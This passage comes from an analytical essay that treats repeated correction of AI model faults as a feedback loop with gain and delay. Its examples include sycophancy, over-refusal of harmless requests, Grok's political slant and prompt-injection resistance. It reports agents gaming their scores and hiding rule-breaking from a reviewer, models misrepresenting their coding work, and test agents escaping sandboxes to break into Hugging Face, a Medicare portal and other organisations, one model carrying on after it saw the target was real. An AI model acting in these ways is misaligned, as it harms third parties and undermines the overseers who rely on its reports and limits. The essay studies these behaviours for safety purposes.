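The failure to recover is hard to reconcile with the simple theory, in which a stable correction returns the model to its target after an error of any size. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the model's answers after prolonged training, which *EntroPIC* tries to prevent by controlling entropy. The effective gain probably fell as the model moved away from the target, which would limit the basin, the range of errors from which the model can recover.

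They also explain why repeated rounds may never settle. A theorem from earlier work guarantees steady convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers that the main model learns to give. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the reward can lead the main model to learn very different answers.

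#### Pooled data and accumulated correction

Keeping all past preferences resembles accumulated correction in one way. Preferences against a fault in an early model stay in the pool and keep discouraging that fault after later models stop showing it. A reward model trained only on the latest answers may have no examples of the fault, so it could fail to penalise it when the next round restarts from the original model.

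However, pooling preferences doesn't strengthen the correction the way a running total of errors does. If a model flattered users in four successive rounds, the pooled data would give the reward model better evidence that people prefer honest answers, but it wouldn't necessarily make the reward for honesty four times as large. Pooling reduces noise, much as averaging several test results does, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will reach zero.

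Another comparison by Wolf and colleagues supports this interpretation. Using a sample from all past rounds that was no larger than one round's data worked only slightly better than using the latest round alone. By the fourth round, the full pool was four times as large as that sample, so most of its advantage probably came from the amount of data rather than from retaining examples of old faults.

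### Corrections that strengthen another fault

Africa and Mani's experiments with consistency training show how much the effect of one correction can vary between faults. They cover only one round of correction, so they can't show whether errors settle or oscillate over several generations. The table gives their results for two methods that compare a neutral prompt with a version containing a misleading cue. One method trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations on both.

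| Planted fault | Change when matching answers | Change when matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow examples | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on misleading cues in reviews | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies between answers and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. The reward-hacking models used many different tricks, whereas the sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. The sycophantic models also flattered users in many of their answers to neutral prompts, so consistency training spread a fault that was already in the standard. The effect depended strongly on earlier training. Among Llama models, five methods that train a model on its own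 selected or revised answers raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but barely changed it in versions already trained with RLHF.

Consistency training had some side effects outside the planted faults. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, rising in 489 of 494 runs. In a line of models, a side effect like this would add to the renewed bias on one dimension whenever developers corrected another.

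Applying more of a method didn't reliably correct more. Several of the methods generate multiple candidate answers and train on the highest-scoring one. When Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 in a model with planted reward hacking, the reward hacking didn't fall steadily as the number rose. Using a single candidate, with no selection, worked about as well as any other number. Millidge's argument requires that more of an adjustment moves a model further in the intended direction, which wasn't the case in this setting.

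Control models were trained on single answers of their own, without any scoring. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and barely changed sycophancy, whereas two methods that selected or revised answers raised sycophancy by 4.2 and 7.8 points. The selection and revision steps therefore seem to have caused much of the increase in sycophancy. These faults were all planted deliberately, and a fault that arises in ordinary training might respond differently.

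### Corrections designed by AI systems

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI systems could design corrections themselves. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and tried again. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

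They measured success by the share of the gap closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The fraction of the gap closed is close to the definition of gain, which is the fraction of a measured error that one correction removes. If developers could repeat an 85% correction in every generation, the error from a bias b renewed each generation would settle at about 1.2b.

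That would be optimistic, because the reported score is the best of roughly 150 noisy results and so partly reflects luck. The comparison with people is also uneven, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison.

The experiment also doesn't form a line of generations, because each attempt started again from the same target model. The agents inherited methods and notes from earlier attempts, but the model didn't inherit earlier errors. Wolf and colleagues' restarts were similar.

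#### Checking for side effects

A strong correction can score well by damaging the model in other ways. For example, a model that refuses everything would never comply with a harmful request. Chen and colleagues therefore tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions after each attempt. They rejected any method if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores fell entirely below the original model's.

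Some of the agents' methods and some of the human researchers' ideas failed this check. For three of the seven faults that people worked on, no human idea both passed the check and improved the safety score. The winning automated methods passed, and the paper concludes that they "largely" preserved general capability.

The check is less suited to repeated correction, because it allows small losses. Suppose each interval extends 2 points either side of the score. A method that lowers the score by 3 points would still pass, because the two intervals would overlap. If developers compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, ten such corrections could lower the score by 30 points without failing the check. Comparing every model with the first one as well would reveal the loss.

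The safety scores can't measure overshoot because the share of the gap closed can't exceed 1. For example, a model that never gives in to a mistaken user could get a perfect score even if it also contradicted users who were right, unless another test included such cases.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against methods that improve only the test score. The agents had to do well on three to five benchmarks, and the overall score fell to zero if the result on any one benchmark failed to improve. Models corrected with the best method for each fault also beat the uncorrected model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

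Chen and colleagues found that the agents had cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded attempts, and excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and others imitated the benchmark in their training data or hid from the reviewer that they had broken a rule. Developers who let AI systems choose their own corrections would need to protect the measurements as well as check the results.

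Two extensions come closer to how companies develop models. In one, agents spent a week reducing all ten faults together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, so the results would show if a fix for one fault made others worse. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 designed a correction for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the corrected model approached the released model's scores on the ten faults. This experiment involved a single correction and tested only those ten faults.

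### A direct test of gain and delay

Gillman and colleagues' bell-curve experiment varies the strength of correction over many generations, but it can't use a gain above 1, and each correction starts from the latest model. A direct test of the theory would also vary the delay and let corrections overshoot the target.

Researchers could begin with a small open model and a fault they can measure in both directions. Africa and Mani's arithmetic task would work with some modification. A simulated user proposes an answer, and the model marks it right or wrong. The error could be the percentage of wrong answers the model confirms minus the percentage of right answers it rejects.

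Researchers would then introduce an error of 10 points and add a fixed set of flattering examples to every later round of training, enough to add about 2 points. To correct the error, they would add examples of honest disagreement if the model agreed too much, or of justified agreement if it agreed too little. They would run trials on copies of the first model to find how many examples remove one point. They could create a delay by withholding the latest scores.

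The table gives the errors that the model of inherited error predicts for six lines. A delayed line receives no correction until the first score is available.

| Gain | Delay | Gen. 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| 0.5 | none | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
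| 1 | none | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 4 | −6 | −8 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 6 | −4 | −16 | −20 | −14 | 4 |

The uncorrected line tests whether successors inherit errors in full and whether the bias is constant, as the predictions for the other lines assume. If its error rises by the same amount each generation, both assumptions hold. If the rise slows, the inherited share is probably below 1 or the bias is shrinking. Researchers could then revise the equation and publish new predictions for the other five lines before training them.

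The three lines with a gain of 1 should differ most clearly. Without delay, the error should settle at 2 points. With a delay of one generation, it should swing in a cycle that repeats every six generations, and with a delay of two, the swings should grow. If the delayed lines settled instead, the most likely explanations would be a lower inherited share or weaker corrections than planned. The uncorrected line and the trials on copies would help to tell these apart.

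Six lines of eight generations, with eight random seeds each, would require 384 training runs. At half an hour per run, as in Chen and colleagues' study, they would take 192 hours on a single chip, plus testing time. The researchers should also measure honesty on other tasks, caution and general ability in every generation, and keep one flattery test that plays no part in the corrections. Otherwise a line could appear to settle on target when its models had only learned to pass the arithmetic test.

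## Corrections observed in deployed models

AI companies have corrected deployed models many times, but they have rarely held everything else constant, as that experiment would require. A release usually changes the training data, rewards and tests together. So when a trait swings from one fault to its opposite, the correction may have been too strong, but the developer may also have changed the target, rewritten the test, or shifted the trait by accident while working on something else.

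Google described an overcorrection in its Gemini app in February 2024. The app had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as people of colour, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, described two faults in a company post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that these faults led it to "overcompensate in some cases" and to be too conservative in others.

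The strength of Google's correction, which looks like a gain above 1, was only part of the problem. Google wanted to fix the sameness of the people in pictures of doctors or chief executives, and a request for a wartime German soldier didn't have that fault. Weaker tuning would have put fewer inaccurate faces into historical scenes but left more of the sameness in the other pictures. No single gain suits both kinds of prompt. Google needed to tell them apart, much as a chip factory does better with a separate estimate for each product.

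### Flattery in OpenAI's models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In the model of inherited error, b rose and u fell in the same release, so the April episode was a failure of correction without overshoot.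 Users in a small trial had liked the new version, as expected if the raters themselves prefer agreement.

Restoring an old version of a model removes everything the update added, good and bad, but leaves whatever flattery the older version already had. OpenAI still had to deal with that flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, announced that the company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback from users.

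The larger correction came with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for flattery on conversations that resembled real use, and used that score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common in the fast version than in GPT-4o for free users and 75% for paying ones. The figures from real users matter more than the test scores because the test resembles the training conversations. They are preliminary, though, and a grader that missed some kinds of flattery in the test would also miss them in real use.

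The April version of GPT-4o cannot be placed on this scale, because OpenAI's release process did not include a flattery test at the time and the 0.145 is for the version that was current in August.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic compared with GPT-4o, according to an analysis of the backlash by Surge AI, a company that runs human evaluations of AI models. On 15 August OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no rise in flattery.

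OpenAI's models went from too agreeable to too cold and then to somewhere in between, which looks like a simple overshoot. The flattery score can't confirm this because it stops at zero, so a cold model and a properly frank one would both score close to zero. OpenAI published no score for coldness. Its remark that the warmer revision was no more flattering counts against a simple overshoot. If warmth rose while flattery did not change, the two aren't opposite ends of one scale, and coldness was at most a side effect of the correction for flattery.

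It seems plausible that GPT-5's manner changed as a side effect of training against flattery, but the public evidence can't separate that effect from the change of model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o with a new system, in which a router sends each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and a new system can have a different manner for reasons unrelated to flattery. OpenAI also removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu on the day of the release, so some of the users' anger was probably about losing a familiar product.

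The later figures come from different tests, so they don't extend the series. In October 2025 OpenAI compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with a replacement launched on 3 October, and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short when users showed signs of distress. It built new test sets for that launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers emotional reliance, a related trait, and records an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, in long simulated conversations. That test counts replies that break safety policy, so its results can't be compared with the earlier figure of 0.052.

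Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but also mentions "wet blanket" responses. The term suggests that the model discourages users where it would previously have flattered them. Naming this opposite fault lets evaluators record errors in both directions.

### Refusing harmless requests

Early chat models often refused requests that only sounded dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its previous models had often refused requests unnecessarily. This happened partly because, as OpenAI explains, developers had traditionally trained models either to help fully or to refuse outright. That approach works badly for questions about biology or computer security that have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one.

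Earlier models were trained to sort requests into allowed and forbidden. GPT-5 replaced this with "safe completions", a training method that judges the safety of the answer instead. The change gave the developers a better actuator, but it also changed the target behavior. The right response to an ambiguous question used to be a refusal or a full answer, and now it is often a partial answer. Refusal counts from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable, because the models were trained toward different targets.

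Anthropic's recent rates are very low. The first three figures below come from its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and the other three come from its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.05% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.23% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.71% |
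| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.41% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.06% |

The refusal rate falls, climbs for a while and falls again, but this may partly reflect changes in the test. Anthropic changed several of its categories for the Mythos card, adding one for illegal and controlled substances. Results for a single model also vary between tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Opus 4.6 refuses 0.04% of harmless requests that come with rich context, compared with 0.71% on another test. That ratio is larger than the ratio between any two models in the table.

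Mythos Preview refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.6, but it failed to give a harmless response to 2.16% of dangerous requests, up from 0.73%. Nearly all of the increase came from the new category of controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than a twentieth. A gap in that one subject explains the increase better than a general correction for over-refusal that went too far. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

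In computer security, by contrast, the companies have chosen to refuse too much. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests far more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic reports that it also refuses more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic set a wider safety margin on its classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, knowing that they would block some harmless ones. These classifiers make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models and cause friction for ordinary users. It also describes a plan to start conservatively and relax the safeguards later.

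The companies changed how many wrong refusals they were willing to accept, and they announced both the stricter phase and the looser one in advance. An outsider who saw only the refusal rates would see a swing from too strict to looser, but the correction loop was working properly, since it followed a changed target.

#### A swing in answers about biology

The clearest back-and-forth movement in any of these cards is in biology. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports scores for three successive models on the same test, so a change in the test can't explain the movement. The table converts these scores into error rates.

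| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but over-refused | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Dual-use, handled unsafely | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Severe, handled unsafely | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless questions than GPT-5.5 but mishandled slightly more of the dangerous ones. Both changes reversed with Astra. Subtracting severe failures from over-refusals gives a rough measure of strictness, which is 4.1 for GPT-5.5, −4.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Astra. The sign alternates and the change between releases shrinks from 8.7 points to 6.6, as expected if the gain is high but stable.

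But the sum of the two errors fell from 12.5 to 6.8 to 2.4, which we wouldn't expect if OpenAI had only pushed the boundary back and forth, because one error would have grown whenever the other shrank. Astra is better than GPT-5.5 in all three rows, so the models also became better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. OpenAI attributes this partly to extra training near boundaries where earlier models were weak. That training could have left the remaining strictness slightly different from one release to the next without anyone overcorrecting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra as a whole improved on both unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals. But unnecessary refusals didn't improve in biology, where the card itself notes a slight regression.

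A faulty test can also produce a swing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of acceptable responses to hateful requests as 0.808, 0.927 and 0.943 for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated the drop and found requests to translate hateful text, which its policies permit. If it had trained the next model against that score without checking, this measurement bias would have taught the model to refuse permitted translations.

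### Political slant in Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed the politics of its chatbot Grok partly by rewriting the system prompt, which takes effect at once. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed it. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, the social network. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised edit and started publishing its prompts, so that outsiders can read at least part of the correction, which is rare.

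Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of the established media. In early July xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims. A few days later the company apologised and instead blamed an update to surrounding code, which had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. Some of these were to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people.

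The New York Times measured the slant of successive versions of Grok for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), using 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

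The order of events fits an overshoot, since xAI pushed Grok away from the established media and within days it was posting extremist material. The newspaper put the same questions to each version, so a changed test is unlikely to explain its results. On xAI's account, however, the extremist posts came from an accident with old instructions, and nobody outside the company can check how much each set of instructions contributed. xAI also launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, during the same period. And too strong a push to the right doesn't explain why a third of the answers moved left. If the published instructions caused both movements, they had side effects on other dimensions, like the corrections for flattery and caution that disturbed each other.

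The target is the hardest part to identify. Musk says he wants Grok to be politically neutral. On 10 July, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The next day Grok named low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his. The change reduced the error measured against Musk's own opinions but may have increased it measured against neutrality. Grok's answers to the newspaper's questions show which way it moved, but whether the movement was a correction or an overshoot depends on where the target lies, and people disagree about that. For the July shift, the explanation that the target follows Musk's views has at least as much support as the explanation that the gain was too high.

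Grok is also a weak case for the theory of generations, because most of these corrections did not change a model's weights. Deleting a line from a system prompt does not carry over to a successor, which starts with whatever slant its own training gave it, plus the instructions then in force. OpenAI considers system prompts easy to change but more limited in their effect than further training, so it followed its April edit with new training for GPT-5.

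### Traits that improved without a swing

Correction is less erratic than the traits that reversed would suggest on their own. Resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email the model reads, has improved at nearly every release. The table gives the failure rates implied by the scores in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6.

| Route of the attack | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
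|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services such as email | 35.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Search and function calls | 57.7% | 43.2% | 30.3% | no score | 9.0% |

By September both tests had become too easy, and OpenAI dropped them. On a harder test that uses an automated attacker, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

OpenAI's reasoning models became much more honest about failed work in one step, from o3 to the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't finish a task. When asked about images that OpenAI had removed, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The rate fell from 61% to 11% when search tools were broken, and from 47% to 17% on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI has continued to report progress on related tests. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6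 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra.

Some of this steadiness comes from the tests. The tests in these tables don't measure how often a model ignores a legitimate instruction in an email or gives up on a coding task it could have finished, so the scores would have improved smoothly even if correction had overshot on either trait. Flattery and refusal may look more prone to swings simply because users notice overcorrection and complain about it.

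A third pattern is a fault that grows for a while before it shrinks. In simulated use by its own staff, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely in minor ways such as acting when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. Astra reversed the trend, with about 53% fewer of the more serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Successive models could also work for longer on their own, so the bias may well have been growing faster than the correction. There is no sign of the opposite fault, doing less than the user intended.

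### Why these histories don't yield a gain

Three or four releases cannot identify a gain. The biology scores show why, even though all three come from one test, which makes them about the best data that anyone outside a company has.

Successive models over-refused 8.3%, 1.1% and 2.2% of harmless questions. Proportional correction without delay has two unknowns, the gain k and the bias b, and the three scores supply two equations, so some pair of values will fit exactly. That pair is a gain of 1.15 and a bias of 2.4 points, which makes the correction slightly too strong to approach its resting value without overshooting. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate were one point higher (2.1%) and Astra's one point lower (1.2%), the same calculation would give a gain of 0.85 and no overshoot. The card gives no margin of error for these scores that would rule this out.

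The estimated gain changes again, to 1.76, when the measure is over-refusals minus severe failures (4.1, −4.6, 2.0). This is close to the stability limit of 2.

Allowing for delay makes the gain and bias even harder to estimate. If OpenAI corrected Astra using results from GPT-5.5, the last two scores fit a gain of 0.2 with a bias of 2.8 points just as well as a gain of 0.8 with a bias of 7.7. GPT-5.4's score would distinguish the two pairs, since the first implies that it over-refused about 50% of harmless questions and the second about 19%, but the table starts with GPT-5.5. A fourth release would add one equation, but the developer might also have changed the gain or bias by then, and the calculation assumes that both stay constant.

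The flattery scores include only one step measured on the same test, a drop from 0.145 to 0.052. If training added no new flattery, OpenAI removed 64% of the original error. If training added 0.05, the correction was equal to 99% of the original error. Both percentages hold only if zero on the test is the right amount of agreeableness.

Even when progress is steady, the gain is not constant. For attacks through connected services, each of the first two releases after GPT-5.1 removed more than 90% of the failures. For attacks through search and function calls, the same two releases removed 25% and then 30%, and the next two averaged about 45% each. These are closely related faults in the same models, so prompt injection may not have a single gain.

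The scoring rule can also make a model appear to lapse and its successor to recover. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI reports scores of 57.7, 50.9 and 56.8 for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These scores include a penalty for long answers, and GPT-5.1's answers were much longer. Without the penalty, the same answers score 63.1, 64.2 and 60.7, and the dip disappears. Developers often make such adjustments for good reasons, and OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and data all change. The model behind a name can change too. OpenAI notes in its card for GPT-5.3 Instant that the comparison values come from the latest versions of older models.

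The size of the correction would be the most useful information, but developers rarely publish it. OpenAI says that the relative weighting of rewards shapes how a model ends up behaving. It has disclosed that it rewarded GPT-5 for low flattery scores, but not how much that reward counted relative to the others. xAI publishes the wording of its instructions, which doesn't provide a numerical measure of the correction's size. Readers can learn from these records what a company changed and what happened next, but they have to guess how strong the correction was.

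## Observed delays between an error and its correction

Outsiders can estimate the delay d more easily than the gain, because companies often publish dates but rarely publish how strong a correction was. Few public accounts date all four stages of a fault: when it arises, when someone notices it, when someone works out the cause, and when the company releases a corrected model.

The table covers four cases. The first is the GPT-4o update that flattered users. In the second, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the third, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the fourth, Claude models taking hacking tests broke into the systems of three real organisations.

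| Case | Fault appears | Company notices | Time to notice | Cause understood | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Release on 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 3 days | Early assessment by 2 May | Old version restored from 28 April; GPT-5 on 7 August |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, linked to the attack on 20 July | 9 days | By August | None named |
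| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | At most 55 days | – | None named |
| Claude breaches | From April 2026 | 24 July | 85–114 days | By 30 July | None named |

The flattery dates come from OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025, and the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November 2026. The dates in the last row come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That row gives a range because the report places the earliest breach in April without giving a day.

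The date a company discloses an error is a poor substitute for the date it found the error. Anthropic published its account on 30 July but had found all three breaches by 24 July. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took 84 days to report the Medicare access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The 84 days ended with an email on 10 September, at least four weeks after OpenAI's security team recorded the access. Outsiders published another case before OpenAI did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI has since adopted a reporting framework with a slower track for cases that affect third parties, so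 long gaps between discovery and disclosure will probably continue.

### Conduct and values

All four cases are faults of conduct, which are an imperfect stand-in for value errors. A break-in happens at a particular moment and leaves logs, but the disposition behind it forms earlier, during training. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack and found that cheating had increased during them. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and training rewarded the result. The disposition was therefore older than the nine days in the table.

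Anthropic considers its own breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Values still played some part. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. A newer internal model stopped when it realised the same thing. Anthropic warns that these incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that the newer model had better values.

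### Where the time went

The Claude breaches went unnoticed for about three months because nobody was looking for them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Finding the incidents took a day or two, so routine reviews could have removed most of the delay.

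OpenAI took three months from the first unauthorised file to recognise the problem. People there noticed signs of trouble well before the attack but didn't understand them. Agents first wrote an unauthorised file to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, on 20 April. By 26 May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through Artifactory and instances of forbidden internet access. An alert on 27 June led responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had taken Artifactory down, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. Incident response leaders still didn't know how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

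Before the flattering version of GPT-4o was released, some of OpenAI's expert testers also felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test scores and the user trial were favourable, though these were more biased than the testers' judgement.

Containing an error can be much faster than correcting it. OpenAI reports that on 28 July 2026, monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers by OpenAI models under test, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. Staff can stop a test run in that time, but a correction that a successor inherits has to go through training.

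### A fault that outlasted several releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait closer to a value error, although a harmless one. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI measured the habit in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. It found that use of the word "goblin" had risen 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

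A larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation, which found the cause. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" one gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. These mentions also spread to answers without that setting, and training data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples of them.

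OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the next model was the first that OpenAI could correct from the start. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, despite never having had the Nerdy setting. The delay d was at least 1 for a correction based on measurements of GPT-5.4. OpenAI first measured the habit in GPT-5.1, and four more numbered versions came out before a full correction was possible, so d was at least 4 counting from GPT-5.1.

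In the meantime, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, which a successor doesn't inherit.

Faults in the training process can be hard to find because they may have no visible effect. Several companies read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. They try not to reward or punish this text in training, since that could teach a model to hide incriminating thoughts. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs accidentally did so, in models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Instant and several others, before OpenAI found the mistake with a new automated system. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly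 accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a similar error at Anthropic affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos, and exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward.

Delays can be measured only for errors that someone has found, so the observed delays make correction look faster than it is, especially for subtle errors.

### Time between releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. OpenAI has moved at a similar pace, from GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, which is six numbered versions in 336 days, or an average of one every 56 days.

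These intervals depend on what counts as a generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced new versions of GPT-5.6 four weeks after the first ones, under the same name. A repaired model counts as a generation here, so the true interval may be shorter than the time between version numbers.

### Estimates of d

The table gives d and the permitted gain for the shortest lag, the longest lag and the Medicare case, with generations 60 or 30 days apart. As before, d is the lag divided by the interval between generations, rounded down.

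| Lag | Generations every | d | Stable for k below | No oscillation for k up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (flattery) | 60 days | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 days (flattery) | 30 days | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 55 days (Medicare) | 60 days | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 55 days (Medicare) | 30 days | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 114 days (Claude breaches) | 60 days | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 114 days (Claude breaches) | 30 days | 3 | 0.445 | 0.105 |

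If the first Claude breach happened at the end of April rather than the beginning, the lag was 85 days and d is 1 or 2 instead of 1 or 3.

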